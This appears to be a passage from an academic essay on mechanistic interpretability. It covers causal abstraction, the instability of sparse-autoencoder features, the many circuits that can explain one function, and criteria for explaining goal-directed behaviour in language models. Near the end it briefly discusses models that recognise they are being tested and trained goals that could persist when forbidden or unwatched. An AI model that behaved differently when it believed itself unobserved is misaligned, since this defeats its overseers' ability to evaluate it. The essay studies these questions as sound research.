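for every intervention i that ω covers, where "run" means the values that all the variables take under the intervention. In other words, researchers get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

A version of their example has four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each either 0 or 1. The network must answer yes if both pairs, x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄, are equal or if both are unequal. Its first layer has four units:

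h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, later layers compute

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b))

which is 0 when a and b are equal and 0.01 when they are not. The network's answer is yes when y is 0.

The proposed algorithm has three steps. B₁ is 1 if the first pair is equal and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for the second pair, and C is 1 if B₁ and B₂ are equal. To translate, set B₁ to 1 when h₁ = h₂, B₂ to 1 when h₃ = h₄, and C to 1 when y = 0. For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, the two models give:

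| Intervention | Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | h = 1, 0, 0, 0 and y = 0.01 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 1, C = 0 |
| Make the first pair count as equal | h = 0, 0, 0, 0 and y = 0 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, C = 1 |
| Make the second pair count as unequal | h = 1, 0, 1, 0 and y = 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, C = 1 |

Each row of the network translates into the same row of the algorithm. The other inputs work the same way, so the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. No single unit corresponds to B₁, which depends on h₁ and h₂ together.

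The condition can also rule out an algorithm that always gives the right answer. One such algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄, then checks whether the two results agree. It gives the same answer as the original algorithm for all 16 possible inputs, but this network doesn't work that way. All four hidden units are zero for both 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1, although x₁ equals x₃ only in the first case, so no translation could recover the result of that comparison from the hidden units.

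In this framework, variables like B₁ serve as features, and the algorithm's arrows, which show which variables depend on which, serve as a circuit. Neither is much use without the other. Geiger and colleagues argue that what an internal variable represents depends on its role in the algorithm. B₂ represents whether the second pair is equal because it carries that information and the rest of the algorithm uses it. Forcing B₂ to 0 when the pair is equal would make it misrepresent the pair, and the output would normally be wrong as a result.

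Psychologists have used the same task to study abstract thinking. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but researchers have not shown that other primates or pigeons can, and some argued that neural networks would fail to generalise on it. Geiger and his collaborators found that ordinary networks can learn the task, and that a trained one implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂. They couldn't match these variables to groups of neurons, so they first had to rotate the activation space, describing the same activations along new axes. Researchers must therefore decide which translations to allow, because allowing any translation makes the condition far too easy to meet.

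Davies and Khakzar saw causal abstraction as a promising way to unify research on features and circuits, but in 2024 they knew of no study that had fully done so in a real language model. Existing studies either used toy models or intervened in only one layer, so they didn't show how a model transforms its representations between layers. The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues do connect features across layers, and Hu and colleagues cite them as an example of what the two kinds of description can offer together. However, these circuits show which features influence which others, and that doesn't by itself specify an algorithm.

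### The charge of reductionism

Hendrycks and Hiscott object to explaining large models by their mechanisms, an approach they call reductionist. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Complex systems have properties that appear only when many parts interact, so Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should start from these properties and work down.

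Williams and colleagues answer that mechanistic explanation isn't reductionist in this sense. Mechanisms contain other mechanisms, no level is the only mechanistic one, and lower levels are neither more real nor more important than higher ones. Hochstein adds that the new mechanists always held that parts behave differently in isolation, and that what a mechanism does can depend on the larger system it belongs to. This view can also explain properties that appear only when parts interact. Craver gives the example of two toothpicks laid across each other, which can work as a lever although neither could alone.

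This reply is convincing on the question of reductionism. Tracing a circuit of features is hardly like following every molecule, and a direction for honesty could be a component of a circuit. But Hendrycks and Hiscott also have practical objections, which don't depend on what counts as reductionism.

They argue that the weights of a modern model take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp must leave out nearly everything. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model. The omissions will mostly be rare and unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. They also list methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. For example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, but these components performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

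The argument about size is weaker against explanations of particular behaviours, because a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and explaining it doesn't require summarizing the whole model. In a weight-sparse transformer, for example, a circuit of 12 nodes was enough to explain how the model closes a quotation.

The argument about rare cases is harder to answer, because a circuit that reproduces a behaviour on ordinary prompts may be wrong about unusual ones. But the same argument applies equally to Representation Engineering. A single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit, and researchers also find it from a limited set of prompts. Anyone who relies on either for safety has to test it on unusual cases.

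## Whether a network has one correct decomposition

A kidney's tubules exist before an anatomist dissects it, but it is less clear that a network's features and circuits exist before researchers run the methods that find them. Two researchers could divide the same network into different parts, and both sets could pass the tests for belonging to a mechanism.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit divides into smaller ones. They found that feature dictionaries are neither complete nor atomic.

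### Features that split and combine

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text. A larger dictionary had three features instead: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encoded ordinary characters. If larger dictionaries only split features, they would describe the same things in finer detail, and researchers could choose whichever size was convenient.

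But larger dictionaries also contain new features. Leask and colleagues compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. In a procedure they call stitching, they added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed activations better. Reconstruction improves if the feature carries information the smaller dictionary lacked, and gets worse if the smaller dictionary already covered that information, because it is then counted twice. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 features, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in the dictionary with 768.

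Some features in larger dictionaries are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 features. It expressed each feature as a sum of simpler directions, about four on average, from a set of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein combined directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words that start with a capital E.

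The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a network represents "blue" and "square" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, and an activation contains both at strength 1. A dictionary with a feature for each incurs a penalty of 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a dictionary with a single feature for blue squares can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, with a penalty of only about 1.4λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature whether or not the network treats blue squares as a unit.

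The Einstein feature may contain something that the simpler directions miss, because they explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary's directions. But the dictionary alone can't show whether GPT-2 has a variable for Einstein or only variables for the simpler concepts.

### Features that depend on the random seed

Training an autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired up the features of two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the features had similar directions in both the encoder and the decoder. (The cosine similarity had to be at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.)

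For one MLP in the small model Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each had 42% of their features in common. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, the overlap was only 30%. Even with nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in no other run. Some of these were interpretable, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A researcher who had only a dictionary from another run would have missed it.

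In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They used smaller dictionaries and a looser definition of a match. They found that 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while about 10% reappeared in 5% or fewer. These unstable features tended to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features.

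Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in another run, but the space they jointly occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders almost always recovered the other 80. They also partly recovered the plane, but a feature they found in it had only about a 25% chance of reappearing in another run. Twenty directions are far more than are needed to span a plane, so many different sets of directions describe the same activations about equally well.

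If this happens in language models, different runs find the same region of activation space and differ only in how they divide it. This is reassuring, but the region is large. In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 60% of the total, so we can learn little about any one of them from the region alone. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that some unstable features may have another cause.

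Recurrence is still a useful check. When the researchers repeated the training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features could still get high scores for interpretability, but the share of stable ones fell sharply. However, recurrence can't be the only standard, because a method can produce the same wrong result every time. In autoencoders with the original sparsity penalty, 81% of features were stable, far more than in the newer Top-k design, but these autoencoders reconstructed activations less accurately.

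### Many circuits for one function

Circuits have a similar problem, which is easiest to see in a tiny network. The function XOR takes two inputs, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and gives 1 if exactly one of them is 1. This network computes it:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(2(a + b) − 1), output = 3h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs equal to 1 | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 |
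| Both | 2 | 3 | 0 |

One algorithm for XOR is "at least one, and not both". A researcher could say that h₁ carries "at least one", because it is above 0 whenever that is true, and that h₂ carries "both", because it reaches 3 only when that is true. Someone else could say that h₂ carries "at least one" and h₁ carries "both". Each interpretation fits every row of the table.

Activation patching can distinguish the two interpretations. Suppose that only one input is 1, and a researcher replaces h₂ with its value from the last row. The output becomes 3 − 6 = −3, which counts as a no, as expected if h₂ carries "both". If h₂ carried "at least one", the patch would have changed nothing, so the second interpretation is wrong.

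In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether such criteria always leave a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, then searched all of its subgraphs. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, each with about 536 consistent interpretations on average. They also tried two algorithms under causal abstraction's stricter test of matching interventions, and both passed perfectly, with a combined 159 different mappings to the network.

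Larger networks allowed even more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpreted circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings that passed the intervention test grew from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

These networks had only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so there were few cases that could rule out an explanation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four functions. Language models compute far more functions, which may narrow down their circuits further. But they are also far larger, which may allow more circuits. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a network that distinguished handwritten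 zeros from ones and was larger than the four-input networks.

### The cost of finding a circuit

Nobody could carry out the same search in a language model. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small alone form about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that for many kinds of circuit no algorithm is fast in every case, even if it avoids checking every set.

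One task in circuit analysis is to find a circuit below a given size that reproduces an MLP's output on a single input. Many versions of this task are NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, the worst-case time needed to solve them grows faster than any fixed power of the network's size. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks, and for many circuit-finding tasks even an approximate answer is hard to find. Real networks may be easier than the worst case.

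Adolfi and colleagues show that a more modest goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit, is feasible. Such a circuit reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it, but it may also contain neurons that do nothing useful. One way to find such a circuit is to start with the full network and remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks. This must happen eventually because an empty network does not produce the behaviour, and the circuit just before the break is quasi-minimal. Removing the neurons in a different order can lead to a different circuit, so finding one this way is not evidence that it is the only one.

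### Algorithms that outlast their components

The algorithm may be a better candidate for what is really in the network, because it can stay the same while the components that carry it out change during training. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues as evidence that the algorithm also stays relatively consistent across models of different sizes. If so, "drop any name that occurs twice" could be a lasting fact about how language models identify indirect objects, whereas the list of 26 heads describes one model at one point in its training.

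This is encouraging, but it depends on how researchers identify the algorithm. The XOR network matched two different algorithms perfectly. If several algorithms pass a test in every model, researchers who look for one of them will find it every time.

### Translations that do the work

Sutter and colleagues show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that causal abstraction becomes uninformative if researchers can use any translation between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, because almost any algorithm can then match a network that gives the same answers.

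To see why, suppose that every input leaves a layer in a different state, which is plausible when activations are real numbers. A translation can then work like a lookup table. It finds the input that produced a given state, runs the algorithm on that input, and returns the value of the algorithm's variable. To intervene on the variable, it looks up a state that makes the later layers produce the algorithm's new output. The outputs then match perfectly under interventions, even if the network computes nothing like that variable.

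Researchers could rule out a wrong algorithm for the network that compared pairs of inputs only because its hidden units discarded some information about the input. Sutter and colleagues also tried flexible, non-linear translations on models with random weights, and more than 80% of interventions had the predicted effect. These models had not learned an algorithm, so the translations must have supplied it.

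Researchers usually prevent this by allowing only linear translations. That is reasonable if networks store variables as directions, but the test can't confirm that assumption.

### Dividing up the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the rationale that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, researchers should look for them there. An early method divided a whole network into components that add up to the original weights, then used only the most influential ones for each input. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed a version that is more robust and needs less compute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied an improved version to a complete language model with four layers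 and 67 million parameters.

Their method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each piece measures how much of the direction v its input contains and writes the same amount of the direction u. A separate network estimates how necessary each piece is at each token. Training favours decompositions in which few pieces are necessary at once. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when any combination of unnecessary pieces is removed, wholly or partly, and an adversarial search looks for the combinations that do the most damage.

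This requirement is meant to prevent splitting. Suppose that a network just multiplies a number x by 1. A misleading decomposition might have one piece with weight 1 for texts about cats, another with weight 1 for texts about dogs, and a leftover piece with weight −1 so that the weights sum to 1. With only the relevant piece on, the output is always x. But in a text about cats, the dog piece and the leftover piece are both unnecessary, so turning either one on or off should not change the output. The decomposition fails because the output is 2x when the dog piece is on and the leftover piece is off.

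In practice, the method avoided splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave it eight times the capacity, the number of pieces it used hardly changed, whereas transcoders kept adding features. The pieces also spanned multiple attention heads. One pair directed attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. A circuit graph made of heads would show this pair as several components.

The pieces still depended on the seed. The directions in one run had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the closest ones in another run, compared with about 0.8 for ordinary transcoders that each replace one layer's MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues think it quite possible that there is "an entire space" of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single set of true mechanisms. They consider faithfulness more important than agreement between runs.

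Their decomposition isn't completely faithful either. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. A longer adversarial search also found combinations of supposedly unnecessary pieces whose removal drastically changed the output.

The choice of test also affects which circuit researchers find. When given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing bracket. A circuit of 14 pieces makes the same prediction when all other pieces are turned off, but fails completely when an adversary chooses which of them to leave on. A circuit that passes this second test is much larger and harder to follow.

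In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that the weights alone don't show which one the model uses. They therefore train the pieces together with a feature dictionary, so that each piece is on exactly when its matching feature is active. To measure how coherent the pieces were, they showed a language model four texts that activated a piece and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. For a weight matrix in Gemma 2 2B, the language model chose correctly 62% of the time with their method and 20% of the time with an earlier method, which is no better than guessing.

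Cao and colleagues also applied their method to a matrix in the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen-3-8B. However, the method ties the pieces to a dictionary, which brings back the dictionary's problems. Cao and colleagues also left out the requirement that had prevented splitting, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their experiments. Under that requirement, removing any combination of unnecessary pieces had to leave the output intact.

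### What researchers can do

Stricter criteria would rule out some of the competing explanations. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a forum post about a toy network, describes several subcircuits that were all perfectly sufficient and necessary for a behaviour. To separate them, the post tests whether the rest of the network could produce the behaviour without the subcircuit, and whether changing the rest disrupts the behaviour. One set of nodes did best on both tests, but several ways of connecting those nodes still tied.

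Researchers could also prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should reject a completely different account just because it has one more node. There is also no agreed measure of how simple a computation is, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe their own measures as proxies. Tests can also be so strict that they exclude a good explanation, because an adversary can sometimes change the output by combining small amounts of noise from parts that normally do nothing.

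A second option is to accept several decompositions and choose between them by purpose, as pluralists recommend. Leask and colleagues advise trying dictionaries of several sizes to see which suits the task. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. This approach is enough for someone who wants to steer a model or find a bug, but not for someone who wants to know whether the model gave an answer for one reason rather than another.

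Pluralism doesn't resolve the conflict between explanations of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations that had the same purpose and simplified the network in the same way. Explanations that agree on every input tested so far may also make different predictions about a new one.

The remaining option is to explain only what all good decompositions share. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the unit of explanation as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same across conditions. For circuits, Adolfi and colleagues define a necessary circuit as the neurons that belong to every minimal circuit for a behaviour. For features, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from the features that recurred most often. After further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations almost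 as well as an ordinary one.

This seems the best basis for claims about the network itself, but it requires many runs and may leave very little to explain a behaviour with. If a model has two circuits that share no neurons and can each perform a task alone, the necessary circuit for that task is empty.

Agreement can also come from the method. The same sparsity penalty favors combining "blue" and "square" in every dictionary trained with it. Agreement between different methods is therefore better evidence than agreement between runs of one method. For the indirect-object task, Cao and colleagues trained their method without any information about the known circuit, and it found pieces of the weights that detect repeated names, carry out induction, inhibit the subject and move names. Wang and colleagues had assigned these roles to whole attention heads. However, Cao and colleagues knew which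 roles to look for.

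## What an explanation of goal-directed behaviour must show

Researchers have most successfully traced narrow behaviours, such as choosing between two names or closing a quotation. Many people hope to use interpretability to determine also whether a model is pursuing a goal and, if so, which one. To do that, researchers first have to define goal-directed behaviour without assuming anything about what produces it.

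### The behaviour to be explained

A goal-directed system reaches the same outcome from different starting points and recovers when something gets in the way. Philosophers of biology call these properties plasticity and persistence. A squirrel that reaches a bird feeder from any branch, and finds another route when someone blocks the first, has both.

An explanation of goal-directed behaviour must show more than that a system reaches the same end state from different starting points and returns to it after a disturbance, because a marble in a bowl does both. *Organisational teleology 2.0* (Bich, 2024) distinguishes having a goal from converging on a final state, because the final state is only an effect of the process and does nothing to bring it about. The behaviour should also change when the goal changes, even if the surroundings stay the same, which helps to exclude the marble. A chess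 program set to lose will choose different moves in the same position, but a marble's destination cannot be changed without reshaping the bowl. *Mistakes in Action* (Hill, Oderberg and colleagues, 2025) adds that animals have to evaluate activities like building a nest or learning a song against a standard of correctness. A bird can therefore make a mistake in its song, which is not true of a marble that sticks halfway down the bowl.

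A language model might behave this way because of a goal in its prompt. If a user asks it to book the cheapest flight and then asks for the fastest one instead, its behaviour should change accordingly. A goal acquired in training would persist across many prompts that don't mention it, and perhaps across some that forbid it.

Some behaviour only looks goal-directed. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of conversations in which a sales assistant finishes by offering a subscription. It will offer subscriptions too, and many customers will accept, but perhaps nothing inside the model depends on whether they do. One test is to have the customer mention that they already subscribe. A model that was trying to sell subscriptions should then stop offering one, while a model that was only in the habit of ending conversations that way might not.

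### A measure of goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned part of this description into a number. They ask how much better one can predict what a system does by assuming that it pursues a certain goal. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor, with cheese at the left or right end with equal probability. They express the goal as a utility of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If u(d, s) is the utility that the mouse can expect from action d in situation s, the assumption predicts each action with probability

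p(d | s) = exp(β u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β u(d′, s))

where the sum runs over all the available actions d′. The number β describes how competently the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it acts at random, and at a very large β it almost always takes the best action. MacDermott and colleagues chose this formula because it assumes as little as possible beyond a given level of success. The goal-directedness of the mouse is then

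G = max over β of E[ln p(d | s)] − ln(1/n)

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the mouse really does. The first term measures how well the goal predicts the mouse's actions, and the second how well one could do by guessing. When a system makes several decisions in a row, the measure adds up their contributions and takes the later consequences of each action into account.

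If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best value of β is ln 2, and the average of ln p is −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so G is 0.19. Other mice would get the following scores:

| What the mouse does | G for the goal of getting cheese |
|---|---|
| Goes towards the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 |
| Always goes towards the cheese | 0.69 |
| Always goes away from the cheese | 0.69 |
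| Always goes left | 0 |

The mouse that avoids the cheese gets the highest score because β can be negative. It clearly doesn't miss the cheese by accident, and MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a minus sign. The mouse that always goes left is just as predictable but scores 0, because the cheese does not affect where it goes.

That last score depends on where the cheese is. If the cheese were always on the left, the same mouse would score 0.69, and nobody could tell its habit from a goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure only describes behaviour in the situations a system meets. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if an early difference in one choice leads them into different situations.

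The score also depends on which outcomes researchers think of measuring. Suppose someone tells a mouse at random either to fetch the cheese or to avoid it, and it always obeys. The mouse scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese, but 0.69 for a goal that includes the instruction. The definition of success therefore has to include the prompt when the goal is given in a prompt. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the highest possible score for the goal of performing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little.

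In a small simulated world, the score fell, as it should, when the researchers made an agent act at random more often. It also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as success, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system is aiming for it. They have not yet shown that the measure is practical for large systems. They think reverse-engineering a network could have an advantage over any measure of behaviour, because it might identify the system's goals in a way that still holds in new situations.

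### What makes it true that a system has a goal

Dennett (1981) argues in *True Believers* that a system really has beliefs and desires if the "intentional strategy" predicts its behaviour "reliably and voluminously". To predict a chess program with this strategy, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects the move that would best achieve what it wants if its beliefs are true. The strategy also works for thermostats and, up to a point, even for lightning. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best. Lightning may not be voluminously predictable, though, since the strategy predicts little about it except where it will strike.

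On Dennett's view, we can establish that a model has a goal without finding a feature or a circuit. But Dennett also points out that having a strategy that works is different from knowing why it works. If astrology predicted some people's lives correctly, we would want to know what made those people predictable. The same question matters for a model, because someone who knows only that the intentional strategy has worked so far has little reason to trust it in unfamiliar circumstances, and the most dangerous circumstances may well be unfamiliar.

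Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants researchers to look for goals inside the system. A propositional attitude is a state such as believing or wanting that something is the case, for example that it will rain. Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts is not enough to identify a propositional attitude. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even knowing the full proposition is not enough to identify the attitude. A model might represent a war because it believes one has begun or because it is trying to start one.

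Chalmers proposes a "thought log" that records a system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An ideal log would also record which attitudes led to which others and by what mechanisms, so it would contain something like a circuit graph. Chalmers uses "attitude" broadly enough that a thermostat can represent a temperature of 60 degrees and aim for 70, so researchers can look for a model's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind.

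Existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals. Feng and colleagues, for example, trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name the model had linked to which country. Together, the probes could recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Probes like these need labelled examples. Researchers can label examples when they put the goal in the prompt themselves, but not when the model picked up the goal in training, because they don't yet know what that goal is. Such a goal may also be inactive on the prompts they study. Chalmers suggests that a network holds its active attitudes in its activations and its inactive ones in its weights. If so, a feature dictionary trained on activations could easily miss an inactive goal.

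Besides representations, we can look for control mechanisms inside a system. Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Control Mechanisms*, distinguish these from the mechanisms they control to explain how organisms do the right thing at the right time. A control mechanism measures some variable and, depending on the result, changes how another mechanism works. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments driven by tiny motors. It swims forward when all the motors turn anticlockwise. If some turn clockwise, it tumbles and then sets off in a new direction. Receptors for nutrients and toxins control the motors through a signalling protein, one form of which binds to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. The receptors change how much of the protein is in that form.

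Other proteins keep adjusting the receptors to the current concentration of each chemical, so the bacterium responds to changes in concentration. A given percentage change has the same effect even when the concentrations differ by a factor of 100,000. The bacterium therefore finds food by comparing the present with the recent past, and nothing in this account represents its destination.

The idea that a system compares its current state with a target and corrects the difference comes from cybernetics. In the 1940s, cyberneticians took the goal of a feedback mechanism to be the range within which it keeps some variable, such as temperature for a thermostat. Bich and Bechtel hold that control mechanisms in organisms act on other mechanisms and need not keep any variable steady, so they do not accept the cybernetic view as a general account of control.

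Bich takes from the philosopher Hans Jonas the objection that a feedback mechanism by itself serves a purpose without having one of its own. On Bich's account, only systems that maintain their own existence have goals, while an artefact has goals only for its designer or user. Today's language models do not build or repair themselves, so they would have no goals of their own. This may be a reasonable way to use the word "goal", but it doesn't make a model's behaviour easier to explain. A model without goals in this sense could still keep pursuing an outcome despite obstacles, and researchers would still want to know how.

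### What a feature and a circuit would have to supply

Suppose three agents move along a line of numbered squares. Each has a variable x for its current position and a variable g for its destination, and researchers can read both.

1. The controller compares g with x before every step. It moves right if g is larger, moves left if g is smaller, and stops when they are equal.
2. The route-follower uses g once, at the start, to choose from a list of stored routes. For g = 3 it takes three steps to the right, and for g = 1 it takes one.
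3. The announcer always takes three steps to the right. Its g affects only what it says when someone asks where it is going.

The table gives the square where each agent stops.

| Test | Controller | Route-follower | Announcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0 with g = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Starts at 0, and researchers change g to 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Starts at 5 with g = 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Starts at 0 with g = 3, and someone pushes it back one square on the way | 3 | 2 | 2 |

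A feature dictionary could contain g for all three agents, with the correct label "destination", and all three behave alike on the ordinary task in the first row. In the announcer, g has no effect on movement. In the route-follower, it selects the actions, but nothing compares it with the current position. Only the controller uses g to correct its course. To find these differences by examining the internals, researchers have to trace the connections from g to the actions, which a circuit describes. A feature can show that a system represents an outcome, but showing that the system pursues it requires an account of how the parts are organised. *E. coli* shows that organisation can also produce this sort of behaviour without any feature for the outcome.

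One could object that if steering a single feature redirects the behaviour, that feature is the goal and the circuit is unnecessary. Steering does expose a feature that only announces a goal without driving the behaviour. Chalmers also accepts that if amplifying a feature makes a system talk about cats or seek them out, this is some evidence that the feature represents cats.

But steering also redirects the route-follower, which fails if it starts somewhere new or is pushed off its route. Steering also doesn't distinguish a goal from a belief. The controller responds only to whether g is larger or smaller than x, so lowering g by 2 has the same immediate effect as raising x by 2. The effects differ later, because the agent keeps updating x from what it observes but doesn't update g. Similarly, replacing the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku redirected its answer, but those features only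 recorded which state the question was about, and the goal of naming a capital stayed the same.

A feature can also change behaviour just by changing what the model talks about. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet talked about the bridge obsessively. This is good evidence of what the feature represents, but it doesn't show that the model is pursuing a goal.

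A more careful version of the objection would combine steering with changes in the situation. If researchers set g to 1, and the agent then reaches square 1 from every starting point and recovers from every push, something inside it must be taking its position into account. Researchers can therefore learn that a system has the right sort of organisation before they trace any of it, but they would not know how far the ability extends. An agent with a table that lists the right move for every combination of g and x from 0 to 10 would pass all these tests, but it would have no entry for square 12, whereas the controller's rule works on any square.

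Correction is more complicated to trace in a language model than in these agents. The model produces each token in a single pass through its layers, so it can respond to the result of an action only after that result appears in the text it reads. An attribution graph for one prompt could show how the model chooses its next action. To show correction, researchers would need at least one more graph, for a prompt in which the first attempt has failed.

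### How much understanding is enough

The agent with the table illustrates why Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, ask for insights that carry over to new situations. Nobody can test an AI system on every possible input, so they think safety also requires knowing how its parts work together. One of their examples is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. Sticking a label that reads "phone" on an apple made CLIP classify the apple as a phone, which ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. According to Kästner and Crook, this finding made CLIP's behaviour easy to explain and predict whenever an image contained a written label. They point out that a similar weakness would be dangerous in a system that scans for weapons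 at an airport.

The example supports their demand, but it does not show that only circuits can meet it. The prediction relied on knowing what certain neurons respond to and didn't require tracing a circuit. But CLIP only had to classify one image at a time. Predicting how a system will pursue a goal also requires knowing what it will do after an obstacle, and a list of what its neurons respond to is much less likely to reveal that.

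Kästner and Crook want explanations of a trained system's entire functional structure, which is far more than anyone has for a large language model. For a particular goal, it seems enough that the explanation correctly predicts what the model will do in situations that researchers did not use to find the explanation. The bracket circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer met this requirement on a small scale, because researchers used it to predict correctly that the model would fail on long nested lists.

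Others would set a different standard. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announces that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. The team now works directly on problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real problem. Nanda (2025) defends the change in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that someone is testing it, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. By this standard, an explanation of goal-directed behaviour is good enough if it helps researchers detect or change the behaviour.

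Leo Gao, the first author of the OpenAI study of weight-sparse transformers, defends a more ambitious standard, that a circuit should be both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao expects this deeper understanding to remain useful as models change. Necessity may be too strict a requirement, because a component with a backup can contribute to a behaviour even if the behaviour survives without it.

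The appropriate standard depends on the claim being made. The pragmatic standard is enough for a researcher who wants to stop a model from recognising tests and can measure whether a method works. It is not enough to support the claim that a model would keep pursuing the same goal if it had more power or thought nobody was watching, unless the proxy tasks include such situations. Both standards could still require an explanation to predict behaviour in held-out situations, because success at this can be measured.

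### Criteria for a study

Researchers can use the following criteria to check whether a study explains a model's goal-directed behaviour. Someone who agrees with Dennett needs only the first two to say that the model has a goal, while the rest concern how the model pursues it.

1. Phenomenon: the study names the outcome, and the model reaches it from varied starting points, recovers from obstacles and behaves differently when the goal changes.
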